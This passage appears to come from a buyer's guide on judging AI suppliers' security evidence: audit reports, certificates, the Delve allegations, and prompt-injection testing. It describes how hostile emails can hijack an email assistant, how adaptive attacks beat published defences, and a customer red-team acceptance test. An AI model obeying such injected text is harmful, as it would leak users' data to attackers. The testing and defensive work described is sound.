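### How a SOC 2 examination works

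SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a set of examinations that dates from 2011 and follows the standards of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Only a licensed accounting firm can sign a SOC 2 report.

The AICPA's criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier decides which of the others to include. A report on a service that handles medical letters may therefore leave out privacy.

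The criteria are goals, such as letting only authorised people into a system. The supplier describes its system and writes its own controls to reach these goals, for example "managers review staff access every quarter". The auditor then judges whether the description is fair and whether the controls, if they worked, would meet the criteria.

A Type I report stops there and applies to a single date, so a supplier that introduced access reviews last week can get one. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to 12 months. Customers should normally ask for Type II.

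Even in a Type II examination, the auditor checks only a sample. Suppose a supplier promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day, but in a year when 400 people leave, it closes 20 accounts late. An auditor who picks 25 departures at random has about a 27% chance of missing all 20 late closures.

If the auditor finds a late closure, the report lists it as an exception next to the control. The overall opinion can still be clean if the auditor thinks the supplier met the criterion in other ways. A qualified opinion means the auditor found a problem serious enough to limit the conclusion. Some controls are used only after a particular event, such as a security incident. If no such event happened during the period, the auditor notes that nobody could test whether the control worked.

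The supplier leaves some controls to the customer. It may assume, for instance, that each customer closes its former employees' accounts and decides which mailboxes the service may read. The report lists these assumptions, and the auditor's conclusion depends on them. A customer that ignores the list may have a less secure service than the one the auditor described.

SOC 2 reports are meant for readers who know something about the system, so suppliers usually share them only under a confidentiality agreement. A "SOC 2 compliant" badge on a website is no substitute for the report. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026), SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance".

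### Reading a report on an AI service

If the insurer that wants an email assistant receives the supplier's Type II report, it should start with the auditor's opinion, which gives the auditor's name, the dates and the categories covered. If the period ended in March and the supplier replaced its model in June, the auditor did not test the new model. Suppliers often offer a letter to cover the months since the examination, but that letter is the supplier's own statement.

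The system description comes next. It should name the email assistant and cover its search index, its tools and the companies that run its model. A supplier that began by selling document storage may have a description that covers only the storage.

The description also shows how the auditor treated subprocessors. Most auditors leave out the controls of the cloud host and model developer and assume that those companies do their part, so the insurer needs separate evidence about each company. The insurer can also look up criterion CC9.2, on how a supplier manages its own suppliers, to see what the auditor checked. The auditor might have confirmed that someone at the supplier read the model developer's latest audit report, or only that a copy was on file.

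The longest part of the report lists each control, the auditor's test and the result. In the descriptions of the tests, "inquired" means the auditor asked someone, "inspected" means the auditor looked at a document or setting, and "reperformed" means the auditor carried out the control again to see whether it gave the same result. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed examination may rely too heavily on inquiry. If the auditor tested tenant separation only by asking an engineer, the insurer has learned little more than it would from a questionnaire.

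Suppliers may add comments at the end of the report, often to explain an exception. The auditor doesn't test these comments, but a dated fix is still useful because the insurer can ask for proof that it worked.

### Why two clean reports can differ

The SOC 2 criteria include no controls specific to AI. They apply to AI services just as they apply to payroll software, but each supplier decides how to meet them. The table shows how two suppliers of similar assistants could meet the same criteria.

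| Goal in the criteria | First supplier's control | Second supplier's control |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Staff log in with a password and a code. | Staff do the same, and the service checks the user's permissions at every document search. |
| Control changes | A second engineer reviews new code. | A second engineer reviews new code, and a new model has to pass a set of attack tests. |
| Detect security problems | Repeated failed logins raise an alert. | Failed logins and failed tool calls both raise alerts. |
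| Manage suppliers | Staff collect the cloud host's audit report each year. | Staff do the same, and check the model developer's retention settings each quarter. |

Both suppliers could receive a clean opinion without misleading anyone. Their controls differ mostly because of their risk assessments, since a supplier that never considered prompt injection has no reason to write a control for it. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns that a risk assessment can create "a false sense of control effectiveness" if it overlooks matters such as configuration changes and unreliable outputs.

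The insurer should therefore compare the lists of controls and give less weight to the auditors' opinions. It could ask each supplier, "Which controls in this report would limit the damage if a stranger used an email to take over the assistant, and how did the auditor test them?" The second supplier could answer with control numbers. The first would have to say that its auditor tested no such controls, though it might have other evidence.

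### What ISO certificates cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. It requires a company to run a management system for identifying its risks, deciding what to do about them, assigning responsibility for the work, checking the results and correcting failures. ISO writes the standard but does not certify companies. An outside certifying body audits the management system and issues a certificate, normally for three years, with shorter audits in between.

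The standard lists 93 controls. A company records which ones it applies, and why it leaves out the others, in a document called the statement of applicability. It also decides how much risk it will accept. Two companies that protect data very differently may therefore both be certified, as long as each follows its own process.

ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for a company's management of AI. A certified company needs a policy on AI, a process for assessing how its AI systems might affect people, and named people responsible for those systems. An auditor might confirm that the company assessed the risk of prompt injection and chose a response, but would not normally attack the assistant to see whether the response worked.

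Each certificate has a scope statement, often a single sentence. The email assistant's supplier might show the insurer a genuine certificate for "the development and support of the document storage platform at the Dublin office". If the company built the assistant in Toronto, the certificate doesn't cover it. A busy buyer could easily miss the omission because the certificate would still carry the company's name and logo.

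The insurer should ask for the certificate and the statement of applicability, and confirm with the certifying body that the certificate is still valid. It should then check that the scope covers the product and the teams that run it. If the scope is vague, such as "software services", the supplier can ask its certifying body to confirm in writing whether it covers the assistant.

An ISO certificate rarely lists individual tests or exceptions, so a SOC 2 Type II report usually gives a customer more to examine. The certificate can show that the supplier has a routine for finding new risks and is supposed to keep using it, which SOC 2 doesn't emphasise as much. The supplier's latest internal audit findings would show whether it is still using the routine.

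### Routes to STAR for AI Level 2

The Cloud Security Alliance's registry, where suppliers publish their answers to the AI-CAIQ, has a second level for suppliers that have had an outside assessment. The assessor uses the AI Controls Matrix, so the supplier faces more questions about AI than in an ordinary ISO or SOC 2 audit.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes how suppliers can demonstrate AI security. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can extend it to AI security through the matrix, without obtaining ISO/IEC 42001. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can add the matrix's AI and cloud controls to it. Suppliers can also extend a SOC 2 examination, which gives customers a familiar kind of report. The Alliance promotes its broadest package to suppliers in highly regulated industries.

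All these routes lead to a badge showing the same level, but the evidence behind it can differ. A customer should ask which route the supplier took, which product the assessor examined and which of the matrix's controls the supplier treated as not applicable. It should also ask for the assessor's results. Some of the controls are loosely worded, including the one closest to prompt injection, so an outside assessor may have accepted a fairly weak protection.

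### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC-1 is an attempt to certify the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by venture capital, launched it in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Certification works roughly as follows:

1. The supplier chooses the agent it wants to certify.
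2. It hires an auditor that AIUC has accredited. The first was Schellman, the company run by Desai, who criticised the White House accord for lacking rules on independence.
3. The auditor collects evidence about the controls and writes a report.
4. AIUC runs technical tests on the agent.
5. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.
6. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the controls go through a new review every year.

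Certification of an AI agent can go further than a SOC 2 report. In an example from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an agent might make an unauthorised refund. The supplier has to show which tools the agent may use, what limits apply to them and what records it keeps of each call. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control in this example, so a certified agent might act without it.

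Not every control gets a test like this. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Zeltser, points out that documents alone can satisfy requirements on safety and society. It also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as the agent and which tools and data connections belong to it. A supplier could get certification for a version without email access and then sell one that sends email.

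Unusually, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It earns more if more suppliers pass. Zeltser compares its position to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused harm. The argument is reasonable for agents that AIUC insures, up to the policy limit. It is weaker if the supplier buys a certificate without the insurance, or if the policy excludes the harm. A customer that wants to rely on the argument should ask whether AIUC insures the supplier's agent, for how much and against what.

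AIUC acknowledged a commercial interest in outside assurance when it wrote to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. It recommended that financial firms remain free to use other frameworks and warned that relying on a few assurance companies could create "correlated false confidence". AIUC could become one of those companies if its certificate succeeds.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that suppliers in its registry could display the AIUC-1 mark on their listings, and described this as a way to identify agents that had passed independent validation. The Alliance is one of the contributors to AIUC-1. The mark on a listing shows that the supplier has the certificate, not that the agent has been examined a second time.

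AIUC sent the Financial Stability Board the 15 July 2026 release of its standard, which is revised quarterly, so the next release would have been due in October. A customer should check which release a certificate refers to and ask for the latest quarterly test results, including the agent's model version and tools, because an annual certificate can remain valid while those results get worse.

### Warnings about templated reports and the Delve affair

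All this evidence is reliable only if auditors do their work properly. In February, the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy reported accountants' concerns about companies that sell software for preparing audits. The software connects to a supplier's systems and collects evidence automatically, which can save a lot of time. But some of these companies promise a SOC 2 report in weeks or even hours, and refer their clients to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports.

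Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the journal that any five reports from such a firm would be "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Accountants have an interest in discouraging cheaper competitors, and the software companies argue that they make SOC 2 more accessible. But an accounting firm that depends on a software company for referrals also has a reason not to disappoint the clients that company sends.

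A month later, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused one of these software companies, Delve, of something much worse. In *Delve*, the writer claimed to work for one of the company's customers and to have investigated with people at other customers. The main evidence was a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public, with links to hundreds of customers' draft audit reports. An unknown person had emailed customers about the spreadsheet in late December 2025.

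According to DeepDelver, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files contained the same sentence about security software on staff devices. Of the 494, 259 were Type II reports, all with the same tests and conclusions. Each stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the verb missing. Each also stated that there had been no significant changes in important staff during the period. For a control about cyber insurance, every report gave a conclusion about incidents instead.

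DeepDelver alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that accounting firms then signed them. Some drafts contained test results before the customer had described its own system. DeepDelver also said that Delve gave customers minutes of board meetings that never happened and marked security training as complete for employees who had not done it.

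Delve denied this on 20 March in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it doesn't conduct audits or issue reports. According to Delve, its software gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for customers to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report, and customers can choose their own auditor. Delve said that shared wording was to be expected because many companies adopt the same standard controls, and that the board minutes and forms were templates for customers to correct.

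That explanation accounts for the 493 matching reports fairly well, because companies that use the same device software and template will describe the software in the same words. The explanation doesn't account for the 259 sets of identical test results. Auditors who had tested 259 companies separately would be expected to find at least one with a change in important staff, and somebody should have noticed that the conclusion about insurance was about something else.

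Still, Delve says the leaked files were drafts, and the author is anonymous. An investigator would need the signed reports and the auditors' working papers to find out whether the auditors did any testing. If the papers showed real tests for each company, Delve would be at fault for careless use of templates, but if there were no tests, customers had been relying on examinations that never took place.

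Delve repeated its denial four days later and offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests. In April it removed from its network some audit firms that it considered substandard. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. Delve did not admit to faking evidence.

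The dispute had also reached the courts by April. As a result of the LiteLLM compromise, attackers had stolen data from Mercor, which hires contractors to train AI models. Several people sued Mercor, and one of the suits also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants, according to a Business Insider article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The complaint refers to the whistleblower's claims about Delve but doesn't establish that they are true.

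IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from a security research company unrelated to the news agency of the same name, suggests that customers of any such software get written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out its own tests, and ask what the auditor could see and when. They should also find out whether the audit firm has a business relationship with the software company and how many clients it examines each year. A firm with a handful of qualified staff that issues a thousand reports a year cannot spend long on any of them. A buyer can ask its supplier the same questions.

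### Closer checks on the auditors

American accounting firms undergo peer review, normally every three years, in which outside accountants check a sample of the firm's work. If the reviewer looks at only one SOC 2 file, a templated report can seem good, because its defects become obvious only when it is compared with other reports. DeepDelver could see the pattern because hundreds of reports had leaked at once.

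In May 2026 the AICPA alerted peer reviewers to this problem (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*). Reviewers should ask about a firm's links with software companies and whether it completes examinations in a believable time. If the answers are worrying, reviewers will probably need to compare several reports, often about five, from different partners, and look at the previous year's too. If the firm used identical tests and sample sizes across clients and ignored each client's particular risks, the reviewer should treat the work as "nonconforming", meaning it broke professional standards in an important way.

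The firm may then receive a poor peer review report and have to let an outsider examine its finished work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 examinations and contact the reviewers early to help them choose which files to review. Experts also recheck some reviewers' conclusions.

These changes are sensible but will take effect slowly. A firm reviewed in April 2026 might not face the new questions until 2029. Customers can't easily tell which reports a later review would reject, but they can ask for the audit firm's latest peer review report and its date. A large customer can also do some of the reviewer's work itself. If three of its suppliers used the same auditor, it can compare their reports, looking for identical risks, samples and mistakes.

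### Certificates and the deployed configuration

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates and audit reports about a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use of its AI is properly set up and controlled. AIUC profits when buyers want more specific assurance, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives. For example, two insurers could buy the same certified assistant. One could let it search only public brochures, while the other connects it to every mailbox and lets it send messages. The certificate would be the same, but a successful prompt injection could do far more damage at the second insurer.

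Many controls, however, work the same way for every customer. Provider-level evidence may be the best available for these controls, because an auditor with access to the supplier's systems can examine them much better than the customer can.

| Protection | What evidence about the provider can cover | What the customer's setup can change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the supplier's staff | Who has access, and whether managers review it | Very little, unless the customer holds its own keys |
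| Separation between customers | How the supplier divides its indexes and caches | Very little in a standard service |
| Deletion | Whether the default deletion works | Which features keep extra copies |
| Protection against prompt injection | How the supplier's filters and sandbox work | Which outside text the agent reads and what it can do |
| Limits on payments | Whether the payment system enforces a limit | The size of the limit and who can raise it |

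A certificate's usefulness depends partly on how much the customer can configure the service. A translation service with two settings and no connections to other systems may be almost the same when deployed as when it was certified, but an agent that connects to a dozen of the customer's systems could be very different from anything the auditor saw.

AIUC's argument also applies to its own certificates. An AIUC-1 tester may attack an agent that is connected to the supplier's usual tools but not to a particular customer's accounting system. AIUC recommends reassessing the affected controls whenever something important changes, such as the model, its standing instructions, tools or permissions, or the kind of people who use it. A customer could start by asking the supplier exactly which configuration the assessor examined and listing every difference from the customer's own setup. Each difference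 that gives the agent more data or more power needs separate evidence.

### Whether certified suppliers have fewer breaches

TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's website was advertising a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO/IEC 27001 certification when attackers compromised its packages in March 2026. Delve, a software company, had arranged both. Six days after the attack, LiteLLM announced that it would seek both again with a different software company and find independent auditors to check its controls.

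Better auditors might have prevented the attack if they had looked at how the release system stored its credentials. But an honest auditor could easily have tested staff access, backups and code reviews without asking whether LiteLLM had locked the version of its security scanner. The case shows that a company can advertise both documents and still have a serious weakness, but not how often that happens or whether the company would have been less secure without them.

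Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies would not settle whether certification improves security either. Companies that seek certificates tend to be larger and have more valuable data, which attracts attackers. They may also be better at detecting breaches and more likely to have contracts that require them to report breaches. These differences could make certified companies look worse than they are. But a company that already has good security can pass an audit more easily, so a low breach rate might reflect habits it had before it was certified.

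A convincing study would follow similar companies for several years, including some that obtained a certificate during that time, and compare how their breach rates changed. It would have to count breaches that the companies never made public, and check that each breach involved a system within the certificate's scope, so that a break-in at an uncertified office didn't count against the certificate. Until a supplier can point to such evidence, a customer should treat the claim that certification makes breaches less likely as plausible but unproven, and judge the certificate by what the auditor tested.

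## Testing a supplier's protections

An auditor mostly checks whether a supplier runs the controls it has described, while a tester attacks the service to see whether those controls stop the attacks. AI services need two kinds of attack test, and a supplier that has paid for only one may present it as if it covered everything.

### Penetration tests and adversarial tests

In a penetration test, a supplier hires people to try to break into its software within an agreed scope and period. Testers of the insurer's email assistant would examine the login page, API, cloud settings and third-party software packages. They might log in as one customer, change a document number in a web address and see whether another customer's document appears. If it does, the supplier can correct the access rule, and the testers can repeat the request to confirm that it fails.

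The same testers might find nothing wrong with an assistant that forwards private mail to strangers. The mail arrives normally, and the assistant has permission to read it and reply. The weakness is in how the model responds to the text of the mail.

In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, testers write hostile text, put it wherever the model will read it, and watch what the service does. They run each attack many times and report how often it succeeds. A fix usually lowers that rate, but not to zero.

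Customers should check which kind of adversarial test a supplier means. In a jailbreak, the user tries to talk the model into breaking its own rules, for example by helping to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider manipulates the model and the user is the victim. An insurer's staff are unlikely to ask a model for help making weapons, so a low jailbreak rate is little evidence about the insurer's own risk.

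The insurer still needs the penetration test, because it could find a flaw in the program that enforces the list of approved recipients.

### What a test report should state

A usable test report on the email assistant would include these details.

| Detail | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Claude Opus 5 throughout" | The supplier may have changed models since. |
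| Configuration | "Standard instructions, with the optional filter off" | The testers may have used a filter that the customer won't have. |
| Tools enabled | "Mail search and sending, but no web access" | An assistant that can't send mail will never leak anything by mail. |
| Attacker's knowledge | "The testers knew our defences and saw every reply." | Testers working blind may miss what a patient attacker would find. |
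| Number of attempts | "60 different attacks, each run 20 times" | "1,200 attempts" could mean one idea repeated 1,200 times. |
| Definition of success | "Customer data reached an outside address." | The testers may have ignored distorted drafts. |
| Date | "5 to 16 October 2026" | The attacks may be out of date. |

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how the tester defines success. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives an example in which the attack succeeds if the agent obeys a malicious email and discloses sensitive information, and fails if the agent only summarises the email as the user asked. But a filter might stop an agent that tries to send the information. Someone testing the model would probably count that as a successful attack, while someone testing the whole service would probably count it as a failed one. A good report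 gives both rates, so the customer can see how much depends on the filter.

### Results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. For many suppliers, these are the only prompt injection figures available.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 recorded no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, judged that resistance to indirect injection had improved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the November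 card for Fable 5.2 has its own section on prompt injection. A customer whose supplier uses Fable 5.2 should ask for the figures in that section instead of Opus 5's.

OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, which arrive in outside text. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second figure matters more to the insurer because its assistant reads mail from strangers. It implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks worked. In August, OpenAI had reported that 3.77% worked against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The change is an improvement only if OpenAI used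 equally strong attacks both times.

Google has explained its testing method more clearly than its results. Its programs rewrite a malicious email repeatedly, using the model's responses to make each version more effective. Google wants these attacks to be as strong as possible because "weak attacks do little to inform us" about a system's weaknesses. But it reported only relative improvements in its model card for Gemini 3, according to VentureBeat. Halving the success rate of attacks could mean cutting it from 2% to 1% or from 60% to 30%, so a customer can't tell from a relative improvement how often attacks still succeed.

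Opus 5's 2.0% is for an attacker who has 15 attempts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% is an average for single attempts, so the insurer can't infer from these figures that Anthropic's model is about twice as safe. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate applied independently to each of 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

The two models faced different attacks, so this comparison is no better, even though Anthropic's lead now looks very large. Gray Swan collects attacks from public contests, while OpenAI used its own test environments. A developer that attacks its own model harder will publish a worse number, so ranking developers by these figures could penalise the one that tests most thoroughly.

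Some attack success rates include the effect of safeguards outside the model, and others don't. Anthropic published both for an older model, Opus 4.6. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them, VentureBeat reported. In June 2026, VentureBeat described how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta test their models and disclose the results. The four companies published different types of document, and Meta had no system card for a closed model.

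### An outside comparison from November 2026

An outsider can avoid some of these problems by running the same attacks on every model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* does this for 22 models, including some released in November 2026. It starts with realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks based on ones PromptArmor has found in real products. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. The table shows eight of the results.

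| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2 to 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4 to 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8 to 11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8 to 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 5.8 to 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6 to 40.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 42.9 to 57.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4 to 95.4% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repeated tests. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap a lot, so this test doesn't show which of them resists attacks better. Both differ from Grok 4.5 by far more than chance would explain.

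Two of these models also appeared in their developers' figures. Opus 5's rate was 0% in Anthropic's browser test and 10.0% here, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.77% in its developer's figures and 33.3% here. The tasks and attacks were different, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that either developer made a mistake. But a supplier that quotes 3.77% as the risk of its own product is relying on a figure that was almost nine times higher when someone else chose the test.

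PromptArmor's business is assessing AI risk, so it benefits from alarming results, and it advertises how often its attacks succeed. It ran all the models at medium effort, a setting a supplier may not use. The comparison is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't test any supplier's filters or permissions. A customer can check the comparison against Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has a separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection and added new results to that benchmark on 2 December 2026.

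### Why fixed test sets overstate safety

A fixed test set is a list of attacks written in advance. It is good for checking whether an update has made a service worse, because the attacks stay the same while the service changes. However, it is a poor guide to how the service will cope with a determined attacker.

One reason is that a developer may train its model on the attacks in the set, or on very similar ones. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to prevent this. The other reason is that whoever wrote the attacks usually didn't know which defence they would face. Real attackers can study a defence and revise their attack when it fails. Testers call this an adaptive attack.

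*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The adapted attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Google had seen the same pattern with Gemini that year. SecurityBrief reported that simple defences worked well against basic attacks but did much worse against attacks that adapted to them.

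Later work has mostly confirmed this. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI institutes, studied a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. The contestants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes a security researcher's targeted attack in August 2026 on Claude Code with its automated check on. The attack worked 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. A previous test of the same setup, commissioned by Anthropic, had found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each.

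Collecting more attacks may not make an AI agent safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks. Thousands of successful attacks can be rewordings of a single attack, so a customer should ask how many distinct methods the testers used, as well as how many attempts they made.

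### What a test with no successes proves

Suppose a supplier reports 300 attempted attacks on its assistant, none of which succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. If the rate were 1%, each attempt would fail with probability 0.99, and all 300 would fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make 300 failures even less likely, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 1%. When no attempts succeed, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this limit.

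Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can make many attempts even if only 1% succeed. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The supplier's test, in which every attack failed, does not rule out this level of risk. The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes.

| Attempts with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that limit |
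|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect another. They also assume that the tested attacks are a fair sample of the ones the service will face, that the service stays the same, and that the testers notice every success. Very few tests meet all these conditions.

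The test of Claude Code shows how much independence matters. If its 720 runs were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.4%. If all ten runs of a scenario were bound to end the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. The right limit is probably between these two figures, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

A determined attacker breaks the assumptions on purpose. Someone who can buy the same email assistant can practise on their own account until an attack works, then send the victim a single email. That email might have a 60% chance of success even if the average attack in the supplier's test had a 1% chance. The attacker doesn't always need the same product. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) found that 15 to 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

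Attackers differ in skill too. Of the 4,508 people in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, only 1,179 succeeded, but together they did so 157,308 times. The average success rate of 2.8% per attempt combines people who never succeeded with people who succeeded repeatedly, and customers should worry about the second group.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 99%, but the measured figure was 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some targets were probably so hard that repeated attempts made little difference. Customers should ask suppliers for measured rates at one, ten and 100 attempts, because nobody can reliably calculate the other two from the single-attempt rate.

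Measuring how much a working attack costs can be more informative. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, did this for jailbreaks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The insurer could compare a similar figure for prompt injection with what its customer files would be worth to a thief.

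### An acceptance test the customer can run

The insurer can run a modest test of its own before it goes live. It needs the supplier's written permission, because an unannounced attack may break the contract or the law, and the supplier may have to clear the test with its cloud host. The test could go like this:

1. The supplier opens a test account with the model version, settings and tools that the insurer will use. The insurer fills the mailbox with invented letters and claims.
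2. The insurer plants markers, which are made-up details such as a policy number that exists nowhere else. It puts a different one in each place, including a mailbox that the test user shouldn't be able to read, so that any leak shows where the data came from.
3. Before starting, it writes down what counts as a pass. It might allow no marker to reach an outside address and no more than three distorted drafts in 300 runs.
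4. Staff check the fixed limits by asking the assistant, as ordinary users, to send a marker to a forbidden address.
5. They send 30 different attacks through every route that the assistant reads, such as messages, attachments and calendar invitations, and run each one ten times. Somebody then spends a day improving the attacks that came closest to working.
6. They also send harmless emails and check the replies, because an assistant that refuses to do anything would pass every other step.
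7. They look for the markers in the mail server's records, without relying on the assistant's own account of what it did.

The fourth step takes the least effort and may be the most valuable. If the mail system blocks a forbidden address when the user openly asks for it, it should also block an attacker who has taken over the model. This check needs no skill in prompt injection, and its result doesn't depend on which model the supplier uses. In a similar test, reported in *Prompt Injection Evals*, Mikhalev (2026) put six models behind a single boundary, and nothing left the company.

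The insurer must set the threshold before testing, because people who want to start using a product can nearly always find a reason to excuse a failure. One leaked marker should stop the launch until the supplier adds a limit or the insurer turns off a feature. After a repair, the insurer should change one thing at a time and retest, so that it knows what made the difference. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, applied the same principle to 14 models.

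The insurer should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the assistant gets a new tool or data source. It should rerun its old attacks to see whether anything has become worse, and add a few new ones each time. It shouldn't give the supplier the full list in advance, because the supplier could then block those exact emails without fixing the weakness.

A pass is limited evidence of security, because the 300 runs contain just 30 distinct attacks, written by people who probably don't attack AI systems professionally. The insurer would learn that its own setup has no obvious weaknesses and that its fixed limits work.

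### Testing alone or relying on shared tests

Two people could probably prepare this test in a week and, with a script to send the emails, repeat it in a day. That is a manageable amount of work for an insurer but a lot for a firm with five employees and no technical staff.

No single customer could match the best shared tests. Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes when it relaunched its red teaming contest in October 2026 (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its November contest drew 5.7 million attempts. NIST regards such contests as a unique way to see how AI systems hold up under attack. The contests attract people far more skilled than an insurer's own staff, and thousands of customers can use the results.

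But a shared test can't find a mistake in one customer's setup. The contestants don't know that the insurer connected the claims archive by accident, or that its approved recipients include a partner's unused domain. Both mistakes would remain even if the model resisted 99.7% of attempts, and a customer with no special expertise could find them in an afternoon.

It therefore makes sense for a customer to use shared tests to choose a model and spend its own effort on permissions and limits. A small firm whose chatbot reads only public pages can rely on shared results alone. If an agent can read private mail and send messages, checking the fixed limits is worthwhile even for a firm that can't afford the other steps. A customer that lets an agent move large sums should hire specialists to attack its deployed configuration, and several customers with similar setups could share the cost.

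## Contract terms and checks after purchase

Suppose the insurer's email assistant passes its acceptance test in October. The supplier moves to a newer model in November and hires another company to read attachments in December, and the insurer's own staff connect the claims archive in January. The insurer is then using a different service from the one it tested in October.

Evidence can also go out of date even when the software stays the same. This happened to customers relying on zero data retention when Anthropic began storing text from its most capable models.

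A contract can require the supplier to announce such changes. The customer also needs its own checks, because suppliers sometimes forget and because the customer makes some of the changes itself.

### Promises that need to be in writing

Before it signs, the insurer will have collected dozens of statements from questionnaires, sales calls and web pages. Any that it relies on should go into the contract. Written promises matter most for things the insurer can't see, such as whether a subprocessor trains on its letters, and things the supplier could change after signing, such as the model. They matter less where the insurer has its own controls, such as a mail system that limits who can receive messages, because those work whatever the supplier promised.

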